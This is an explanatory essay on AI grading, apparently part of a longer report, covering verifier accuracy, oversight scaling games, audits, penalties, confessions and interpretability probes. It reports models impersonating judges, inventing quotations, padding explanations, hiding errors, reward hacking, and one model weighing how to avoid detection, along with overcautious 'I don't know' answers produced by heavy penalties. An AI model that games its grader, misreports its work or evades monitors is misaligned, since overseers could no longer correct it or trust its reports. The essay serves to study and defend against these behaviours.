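Without a critic, the model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic made only a small difference to peak accuracy, but the model trained with it kept most of its accuracy as training continued. On hard-to-check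 work, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they need a method that preserves accuracy even if they don't stop training at the right moment.

The critic also misled the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, which must have included many that the solver had answered correctly. The researchers curbed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. With a much weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely said that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues conclude that without such restrictions, debate training probably leads models to exploit the judge.

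A critic like this could harm honest agents. Suppose it persuades the judge to reject 90% of false claims of success but also 80% of true ones. A finished job then earns only 0.2 on average, the same as an admission of failure, so the agent has no reason to finish the job, even though it also has little reason to lie.

An adversarial critic may not always need training. As a low-compute substitute for RL, the research group Arcadia Alignment gave a judge up to 20 answers to each question and selected the one the judge rated highest. On ten coding questions, this raised the judge's ratings but made the chosen answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed the effect, and also selecting the most persuasive critiques brought no measurable further gain. A round of replies helped on coding and logic but hurt on formal proofs, so the best number of rounds seems to depend on the task.

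These experiments with critics and debates used summaries, reading questions, scientific claims, mathematics, code and logic puzzles rather than long agent tasks. A critic could usually read everything relevant in a few minutes. A critic of a week-long project would have to search a huge log for one bad step, and might itself falsely claim to have read all of it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that it is too early to rank these methods for agents in real use. The closest evidence comes from two six-day research projects by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents narrowed their claims after AI reviewers criticised their drafts. But those agents were not in training, and the projects had no comparison group without reviewers.

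## Whether verifiers improve as fast as agents

A verifier that catches most false claims today may miss most of them next year, because developers will be giving agents harder tasks. Verifiers keep pace if, on the hardest tasks developers give to agents, the chance q of catching a false claim stays high enough that agents expect less reward from overclaiming than from admitting failure. This requires q to be above 0.4 when admitting failure earns 0.2 times the reward for success and the penalty for a detected false claim equals that reward.

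A verifier can get better every year and still fall behind. Suppose we rate verifiers and tasks like chess players, with V for the verifier's skill and D for how hard it is to catch a false claim about the task, and

q = 1/(1 + 10^((D − V)/400)).

When the two ratings are equal, the verifier catches half of false claims. In the hypothetical example below, the verifier starts 100 points ahead and gains 100 points a year, but the hardest tasks gain 150 points a year.

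| Year | Verifier's lead | q on the first year's tasks | q on the current hardest tasks | Average payoff of a false claim about a current task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.76 | 0.57 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | −50 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 4 | −100 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

By year 4, a false claim about a current task earns more than the 0.2 for admitting failure. A developer who tested the verifier on the same tasks every year would only have seen it improve, from 64% to 95%. If the two rates of progress were swapped, the verifier would get further ahead each year.

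### Skill ratings for overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used the same formula to study oversight as a game between two AI models, a Guard that acts as overseer and a Houdini that tries to get past it. They had many models play both roles, rated each model in each role, and compared these ratings with the model's general ability. Their measure of general ability was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

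The last column of the table gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guards improve, Houdinis do not | 51.7% |
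| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault planted in a program | Houdinis improve faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge that guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, which splits a large capability gap into stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each stage.

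Suppose the Houdini is 800 points stronger than the Guard in general ability, but the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal ability. In a single stage, the Guard is 400 points behind and succeeds 9% of the time. If the 800-point gap is split into four stages of 200 points each, every Guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so all four succeed 33% of the time. Nesting helps here because the game favours Guards. If neither role had an advantage, splitting a 400-point gap into two stages would lower the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

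### Whether the games resemble real checking

Backdoor Code is the game most similar to grading an agent's work, because the Guard inspects a finished product for a hidden fault. Houdinis also gained the most from general ability in this game. But Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis were more likely to produce a working fault but no better at hiding one. The result is therefore less worrying for graders than the ratings suggest, although the planted faults were often obvious to people and real ones may be subtler.

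The other games resemble grading less. In Debate, one of the two debaters argues for the truth, but a grader may hear only from the agent. In Wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides who won. In all four games, the researchers told the Houdinis what to do instead of training them against a particular Guard. An agent in RL, by contrast, gets thousands of attempts to find out what its grader misses.

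The games also have a different standard for success than grading does. An overseer that has to stop a dangerous AI from escaping must succeed almost every time. Catching half of all false claims may be enough for a grader to make honesty the agent's better strategy, provided the penalty is large enough.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to q. Fifteen models solved more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged the solutions without an answer key. Verifiers rejected wrong solutions less often when stronger models had written them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the share of wrong solutions rejected fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the solvers got stronger. With a penalty equal to the reward, that would raise the average payoff of a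 wrong solution from −0.36 to 0.66.

Those figures describe what happens when solvers improve and verifiers do not. Verifiers improved too, but their performance rose steadily with their problem-solving ability only on problems of medium difficulty. With strong solvers, GPT-4o was sometimes hardly more useful as a verifier than a model with 7 billion parameters. Stronger solvers also make fewer mistakes, so they have fewer failures that they could report as successes. The problems were short and had known answers, and the models are now old, so the figures are only a rough guide to current agents.

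### Training against weak and strong judges

A fixed test cannot show what happens when a model learns to exploit its verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. The judge that scored its answers against a rubric was the weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three still stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect training.

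Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with it on 92% of each. During training, the researchers measured how often all three panel members rejected a criterion that the judge had newly begun to credit.

| Questions | Wrong credits, weak judge | Wrong credits, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
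| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

This is good evidence that a better verifier can stay reliable while a model trains against it. The researchers also trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge, and wrong credits rose by about as much as they had for the smaller model. At least over that range, more capable models did not exploit the same judge more.

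The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak judge, in nearly the same proportions, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was to credit an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion asked for a drug's dose and its main risk, the judge might pass an answer that gave only the dose.

### When the rubric leaves something out

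A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer. The panel compared a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared overall quality without the rubric.

Training raised the answers' completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered their factual correctness by 0.85 and their conciseness by 2.91. The answers also became longer and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were the cause. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to whether its claims were true or whether it avoided particular faults. Rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts a good answer should contain, but listing every way an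 answer could mislead is much harder.

A rubric for a code review could have the same gap. It might give points for a clear summary, a list of flaws and a firm conclusion, but none for listing the files the agent skipped. Even a judge who applied this rubric perfectly would give an agent no reason to admit that it had skipped 20 files.

The stronger judge roughly halved the loss of overall quality. But Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of settings, and they did not test their explanation by changing the rubrics. The panel may also have its own blind spots.

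Cost is another obstacle, because a lab must be able to afford to run the verifier that has to keep pace on every attempt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used GPT-4o-mini to score models' answers during training and occasionally checked the answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost at least 20 times as much per word. In one medical training run, the scores from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%, while those from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

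Leaving out a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step reduced the damage by making it harder for the model to rely on any one shortcut. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised the expensive judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score had peaked at 69.8% earlier in the same run, so the method slowed the decline without stopping it.

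### Verifiers scored against an exact one

Even a panel of strong models can be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task that a program can score exactly. In the task, rules allow or block a software action based on ten facts, such as the user's role and the tool in use, and a model must explain each decision by citing the facts that determined it. The facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can work out which ones mattered in every case.

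The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters against the exact verifier and against seven kinds of flawed verifier. The exact verifier also scored every explanation throughout training. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Verifier used in training | What it rewarded | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
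| Exact | Citing the facts that mattered and no others | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| LLM judge | The same, as judged by a Claude Haiku model | 0.865 |
| Noisy | The same, with a 15% chance of misreading whether each fact was cited | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Decision only | Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Citing the facts that mattered, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.692 |
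| Sufficiency | Citing enough facts to settle the decision, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.667 and 0.639 |

Training with the last two verifiers led the model to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight facts when three had settled the decision. Padding resembles overclaiming, since the model asserts more than the evidence supports and the verifier doesn't check for this. The sufficiency verifier gave one trained model a score of 0.940 when its true score was 0.667.

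The LLM judge did no measurable harm, which suggests a verifier doesn't have to be perfect. In a separate test, it preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time, and it was slightly too strict on average. Overly generous verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same rate of ranking errors. In a repeat of the experiment with different software and models, generous verifiers again did more damage. However, the model lost less than 0.1 with the sufficiency verifier, instead of about 0.2.

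A lab could run the same kind of test on its own judges, but only where it already knows which of two answers is better, and on hard-to-check work it often doesn't know. The LLM judge's good result also comes from a single run on one narrow task.

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. In one study they describe, a model trained with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

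Training makes it harder for a verifier to keep pace because it favours the false claims the verifier tends to miss. A verifier might catch 90% of false claims overall but only 10% of false claims to have read a document. Training would then favour false claims about reading documents, and the average detection rate would fall as the agent made more of them. The detection rate q should therefore be measured on the false claims an agent learns to make.

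### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that verifiers can keep pace with agents. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge found with Anthropic's model Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

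Mathematicians knew within a day that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, although no person could have read it in a reasonable time. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. Dozens of people ran the code and got the same result. Two programs confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted the wording. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

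Mathematicians could be sure that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis was right well before they could follow it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted it after five hours of computing. Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from AI. Its 22 November draft ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove.

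For a claim like this, q is close to 1. An agent that falsely said it had proved the theorem in Lean would gain nothing, no matter how long its proof was or how much more capable it was than its graders.

Progress in AI has also made this kind of checking easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI models to turn their papers into proofs that Lean can check. But *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how models also became very good at finding bugs in checkers, including Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen one try unless someone asked it to. Breitner responded by writing a new checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. The Lean community used this checker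 on the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a proof checker settles

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A checker can therefore determine whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not whether that statement means what people intended.

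An agent could exploit this gap by proving something easier than it was asked to prove. For instance, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is true because there are none. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 defects, including empty statements like this. This problem didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis because experts had agreed on the formal statement before Alpöge's proof existed. A checker also doesn't examine the rest of an agent's report, such as a claim that its method is new.

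Much new mathematics still comes without a machine-checked proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, notes that only about 45% of the 722 papers OpenAI released in October came with any Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. The post also warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that in many cases nobody had yet run those tests systematically.

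Few other fields could have a checker as reliable as the ones for formal proofs. A proof contains everything needed to judge it, but whether a market study is right depends on what customers will do, and whether a medical recommendation is right depends on what happens to patients. People would also have to agree on a formal definition of success, which is difficult for work like a strategy memo. Software falls in between. A computer can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone first has to write a specification that covers everything users care about.

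### Is checking easier, or do verifiers share the agents' mistakes?

The optimistic view is that checking a task is usually easier than doing it, as with Sudoku, so a verifier doesn't need to be as capable as the agent. On this view, each new generation of models also provides better verifiers as well as better agents. The results with stronger judges and the history of Lean both support this view.

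Catalini and colleagues take the pessimistic view that AI verifiers tend to make the same mistakes as the agents they check, because both learned from similar data. The checker in *StateAct* often failed in this way.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' mistakes overlap. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of short texts were related, such as whether one followed from the other. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is about

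k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

On one dataset the correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for a panel of independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

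The questions were unusually ambiguous, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared "mistakes" may therefore have been reasonable readings. Kohli also measured overlap between judges, not between a judge and the agent whose work it checks. Still, the result suggests that a lab may not be able to compensate for a weak verifier by adding more like it.

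Verifiers for hard-to-check work are also hard to train. To train a judge of strategy memos, a developer has to score its verdicts, which is about as hard as scoring the memos. If the developer rewards verdicts that merely sound careful, the judge may learn to overclaim too, for instance by saying it checked every figure when it didn't. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained against judges that reason at length learned to write answers that also fooled a stronger judge kept outside training. In creative writing, that judge preferred one model's answers 89.6% of the time.

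Both views can be right about different tasks. If a proof checker, a database or something else besides a model's opinion can settle the answer, developers can use it to train better verifiers and measure the verifiers' errors. When verifiers have to learn from judgements instead, their mistakes may be harder to notice and more likely to match the agents' mistakes. Long agent tasks often contain both kinds of work, and Gupta and Joshi found no study that had measured how verifier errors affect training on such tasks.

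## Making honest reports pay without checking everything

Graders might be able to deter false claims without catching most of them. The argument's fourth premise is that graders rarely catch false claims about hard-to-check work and rarely punish the ones they catch. A developer who could not catch more false claims might still check a few reports and penalise any false ones heavily. Verifiers would then not have to improve as fast as agents do.

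### Rare checks and large penalties

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats offenders as people who weigh the gain from an offence against the probability of conviction, p, and the punishment, f. If they care only about the average result, deterrence depends on p × f, so a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as much as a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 fine. Because catching offenders costs money, Becker concludes that society would lose least with such offenders by bringing p close to zero and making f very large.

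The payoff inequality allows the same trade of larger penalties for fewer checks. If admitting failure earns 0.2 and the grader catches one false claim in 20, a penalty of more than 15 times the reward makes honesty the better policy. If each check takes an expert 20 hours, as in PaperBench, checking three of 64 attempts would take 60 hours instead of 1,280, and a penalty of just over 16 times the reward would be enough, provided every check was correct.

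*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) shows which reports to check. In the model, a firm knows what its project earned, but an investor can find out only through a costly audit. The best fixed arrangement resembles an ordinary loan. The firm pays an agreed sum, and the investor audits only if the firm reports that it earned too little to pay, which is the report a dishonest firm would want to make.

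A dishonest agent wants to report success, so a grader should audit claims of success and accept admissions of failure unchecked. If half of the 64 attempts are reported as failures, three audits cover three of 32 claims instead of three of 64. This doubles q without adding audits and lowers the necessary penalty to about 7.5 times the reward.

Townsend also shows that random audits can work better than a fixed rule. But audits in the model always reveal the truth, and no audit of a strategy memo can do that.

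The agent must also expect the audits to happen. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that once the report has arrived, the person who promised a costly audit may no longer find it worth doing, and that outsiders can hardly tell whether someone is auditing at random. A lab can largely avoid this problem by having its training program select which attempts to audit.

### Checking part of a report

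A grader can also check a small part of every report. Suppose an agent says that it has read n supplier contracts and summarises the pricing terms of each, but has made up m of the summaries. The grader picks k contracts at random and reads them. The probability of finding at least one invented summary is

q = 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k contracts out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k contracts come from the n − m that the agent summarised honestly. The table shows the result when the grader reads five.

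| Contracts | Invented summaries | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.41 |

A longer task does not by itself make sampling fail. If the agent invents a tenth of its summaries, five checks are almost as effective for 1,000 contracts as for 100. If the penalty equals the reward and an admission receives 0.2 of that reward, the chance of detection, q, must be above 0.4, so five checks are just enough in both cases.

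A single invented summary among 100 is much harder to find, and the grader would have to read more than 40 contracts to get q above 0.4. This matters less if the grader deducts little for an admitted gap. An agent that admits to skipping one contract might still score 0.99, while it would average only 0.95 by hiding the gap, with five checks and no penalty. Sampling fails for small omissions when admitting them would lower the score a lot, as with the duplicate orders at step 23 of the sales analysis, where one admission would undo the whole conclusion.

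Sampling also fails on parts that nobody can settle. Suppose six of the ten invented summaries concern contracts so vague that lawyers disagree about what they mean. The grader can recognise only the other four as false, and q falls from 0.42 to 0.19. If all ten concern vague contracts, q is zero however many the grader reads. Training would then push the agent towards inventing summaries of vague contracts. It would also push the agent towards inventing any part the grader predictably skips, so the grader has to choose parts at random.

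### Side effects of heavy penalties

A very large penalty may have much less effect in RL than the average payoff suggests. Many training algorithms score a group of attempts, subtract the group's average from each score, and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. Suppose two of four attempts falsely claim success and the other two admit failure, earning 0.2 each. If the grader catches neither false claim, training pushes the agent towards each with a strength of 1. If the grader catches one and scores it −15, training pushes the agent away from that claim with a strength of only 1.73.

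A penalty of a million would hardly change this, because no score in a group of n attempts can be more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the group's average. If the grader has a 5% chance of catching each false claim, the two policies have the same average score, but training still pushes strongly towards false claims. The limit is higher for larger groups, at about 7.9 standard deviations for 64 attempts, and developers can remove it by not dividing by the standard deviation. Human offenders also seem to respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of crimes more than the punishment did.

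Auditors can also penalize honest agents by mistake. Suppose an auditor is right 70% of the time, about as often as GDPval's experts agreed with one another, and the developer sets the penalty just high enough that a failed agent gains nothing by claiming success. The average penalty is then 0.8 for a false claim and 0.34 for a true one. Auditing less often and raising the penalty to match leaves both averages the same, so no penalty makes up for an inaccurate auditor.

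If the developer doubles the average loss to be safe, a true claim of success earns only 0.31 and a false one earns −0.6. An agent would then expect to earn more by claiming success than by admitting failure only if it were more than 87% sure it had succeeded. Many agents that had probably done the job would say they had not, or would hedge so much that the report was useless. Something like this happened in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment, where a heavy penalty led the model to answer "I don't know" to nearly every problem.

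People may also refuse to impose the penalty. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high. Similarly, an expert who knows that a guilty verdict carries a penalty of 16 times the reward might give the agent the benefit of the doubt. Duncan and Nolan (2014), in *Disputes, Debt and Equity*, find that when a lender and a firm may dispute the firm's report, the best contracts limit penalties and avoid random monitoring. This weakens the case for combining rare checks with huge penalties when the auditor's verdict can be disputed.

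Finally, penalties can teach an agent to hide its errors better. Training discourages getting caught, which an agent can avoid either by telling the truth or by leaving less for the auditor to find. An agent that skipped a contract might write a summary typical of such contracts, which a hurried auditor would accept, or call its review "extensive" without giving a number. To detect this, a lab could leave some audits out of the agent's score and use them only to measure how often reports are false. If the scored audits find fewer false claims over time but the unscored ones do not, the agent has probably learned to get past the scored ones.

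### Rewarding a separate confession

Developers can also raise the reward for honesty, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's "generous, then cut" schedule. But a score for the whole task still has to balance honesty against success, and an agent that admits failure will usually get a lower score than one that succeeded.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honest reporting separately from task performance. After the model gives its main answer, another message asks it for a confession. The model must list the instructions its answer should have followed, say whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

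One method lets a model that behaved badly collect a reward for reporting itself and still keep the reward it earned from the bad behaviour. Its developers call it an "anonymous tip line" in an essay that Willison (2026) quotes.

Rewarding the confession separately from the main report makes honesty much easier to sustain. In the main report, where an admission earns 0.2 and there is no penalty, the grader has to catch more than 80% of false claims before honesty earns more. In the confession, an honest admission can earn 1, while a false denial earns 1 − q on average, where q is the chance that the judge catches it. If the judge always accepts true admissions, confessing earns more whenever q is above 0. If the judge accepts only 90% of them, q has to be above 0.1.

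OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that differed from its training tasks and were designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

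In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, which might have fooled a grader that did not count. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

### Who checks the confession?

A grader that cannot tell whether an agent did the work may also be unable to tell whether the agent's confession is true. OpenAI trained confessions without labels showing whether the model had complied. According to OpenAI, this worked because a model can usually give a true account with evidence more easily than it can invent a false one that convinces the judge.

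The researchers tested this by using a weak model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, so their scores rose while their accuracy fell. The judge was just as exploitable when scoring confessions, but the confessions became more honest, and the model eventually confessed in nearly all the cases where it had not complied. This is encouraging for hard-to-check tasks because it suggests that a confession can stay honest even when the judge is too weak to grade the work.

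However, a judge that readily believes admissions might reward an agent for confessing to faults it did not commit. If agents confessed after every task, the judge would learn nothing from their confessions. OpenAI counted false confessions and found that confessions were generally accurate, but an invented fault would be harder to spot in a week-long project than in a short letter.

An agent also cannot confess what it does not know. Most of the violations that confessions missed involved ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. Confessions are better suited to catching overclaims than mistakes, because an overclaim by definition goes beyond the agent's own record. An agent that opened 30 of 50 files can check its log and admit that it did not open the other 20, even if it does not know what flaws they contain.

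The main report may still be false, since the reward for it has not changed. If a lab lowered that reward whenever the agent confessed, the agent would again have a reason not to confess. The lab could instead show the confession to the user, or use it to find and fix a faulty grader before the next training run. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments used relatively little computing power and data.

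Developers can ask a model about its own conduct after every task, because asking takes little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic asks Claude, after each response, whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. The model has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These assessments mostly concern what users are trying to do, so they are weak evidence that a model would report its own failures as reliably.

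### Paying only for claims with evidence

A grader can refuse to reward any claim that lacks easily checked evidence. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why this can produce full disclosure. In one of its examples, a seller can withhold evidence of a product's quality but cannot fake it. Buyers assume the worst about anything the seller leaves out, so the seller does better by revealing it.

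Suppose equal numbers of agents have finished 10, 9 and 8 parts of a job, and each can prove how many. If the grader gives every report without proof the average score of 9, an agent that finished 10 gains by showing proof. The remaining reports are then worth 8.5 on average, so an agent that finished 9 also gains by showing proof. That leaves only the agents that finished 8, which the grader can score correctly without proof. A sceptical grader can therefore use proof to separate successes from failures, which it can't do from claims alone.

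In the contract review, the agent could quote the pricing clause from each contract, and a program could search the file for those words. A match would show that the clause exists, but not that the agent understood it. The judge that regraded rubric-trained answers followed a similar rule.

An agent cannot prove some true claims by quoting evidence. If it says 40 files contain no security flaws, it can show that it opened them, but no passage in them proves that flaws are absent. A grader that rewarded only proof would teach agents to report flaws they could point to and neglect careful searches that found none. It would also give too little credit to honest agents that could not show their evidence, for example because they had reached a conclusion by weighing many small clues. Milgrom's argument depends on the grader knowing that an honest agent could have supplied the proof.

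The evidence must also be harder to fake than the work is to do. A log written by the agent's software is harder to fake than a screenshot or the agent's own list of completed steps.

### Reading the model's internal state

An agent's internal activity might show that it does not believe its own report. Bottman and Oblomkov's probe, for instance, could still tell true answers from false ones inside models that always bluffed. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is accompanied by a clear internal signal, which the company's probes can detect while a model works.

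In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary text. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of the activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. RL rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the snapshot.

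In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case closer to overclaiming, in which Claude Mythos Preview had cheated on a training task and the translated text showed it considering how to avoid detection.

These translations are not a direct record of a model's thoughts. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, but not explicitly for being true. Dubach warns in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the text can contain false claims and depends on which layer of the model it comes from, so auditors need independent evidence before they treat it as a finding. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking translations could also teach it to satisfy the reader.

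Tools that read a model's internal activity are becoming more important because auditors may learn less from what the model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such tools. It is less clear how far to trust them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

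An imperfect monitor can still help choose which reports to audit. Suppose a lab can audit only 5% of reports. Random selection catches 5% of false claims, but if half of all false claims are in the 5% of reports that the monitor rates most suspicious, auditing those reports raises q to 0.5. The agent would lose reward only when an auditor confirmed that a claim was false. Training could still teach the agent to avoid being flagged, though probably more slowly than if the monitor's rating directly set the reward.

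No such monitor can catch bad work that the agent believes is good, because the agent has no hidden doubt to detect. A monitor may show that an agent invented its market research, but not that a strategy the agent sincerely recommends is bad.

### Customers and late outcomes

Customers check some work that graders cannot. A traveller discovers at the airport that a booking does not exist, and a company notices when new software crashes. The developer may lose a contract or pay damages far larger than the price of one job. Becker's combination of rare detection and heavy punishment therefore fits companies better than it fits agents in training. But a customer's complaint changes an agent's behaviour only if the developer changes the agent's training, for example by fixing the grader that accepted similar reports.

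This correction works best when customers see the result soon, can trace it to the agent and buy often enough to compare suppliers. A security review lacks the first two advantages. Suppose an agent skips 20 files but claims to have checked them, and there is a 30% chance that they contain a serious flaw. If they do, there is a 10% chance that someone exploits it within a year, and then a 50% chance that the customer traces the exploit to the review. The customer would discover only 1.5% of these false reports. Competition could even make matters worse, since a confident review looks better on delivery than one that admits to gaps.

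Customers are an even weaker check on strategy memos and AI safety research, where the outcome may come too late to correct the agent that did the work.

Outcomes that arrive late can still help train later agents. A lab could give an agent the information that a company had in 2023, ask whether the company should have bought a rival, and score the advice against what had happened by 2026. For this to work, the agent must not already know the outcome, which rules out many well-known cases. The lab would also need many decisions, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. Even then, the lab would be scoring only the advice and couldn't tell from the outcome whether the agent had read the documents it claimed to have read.
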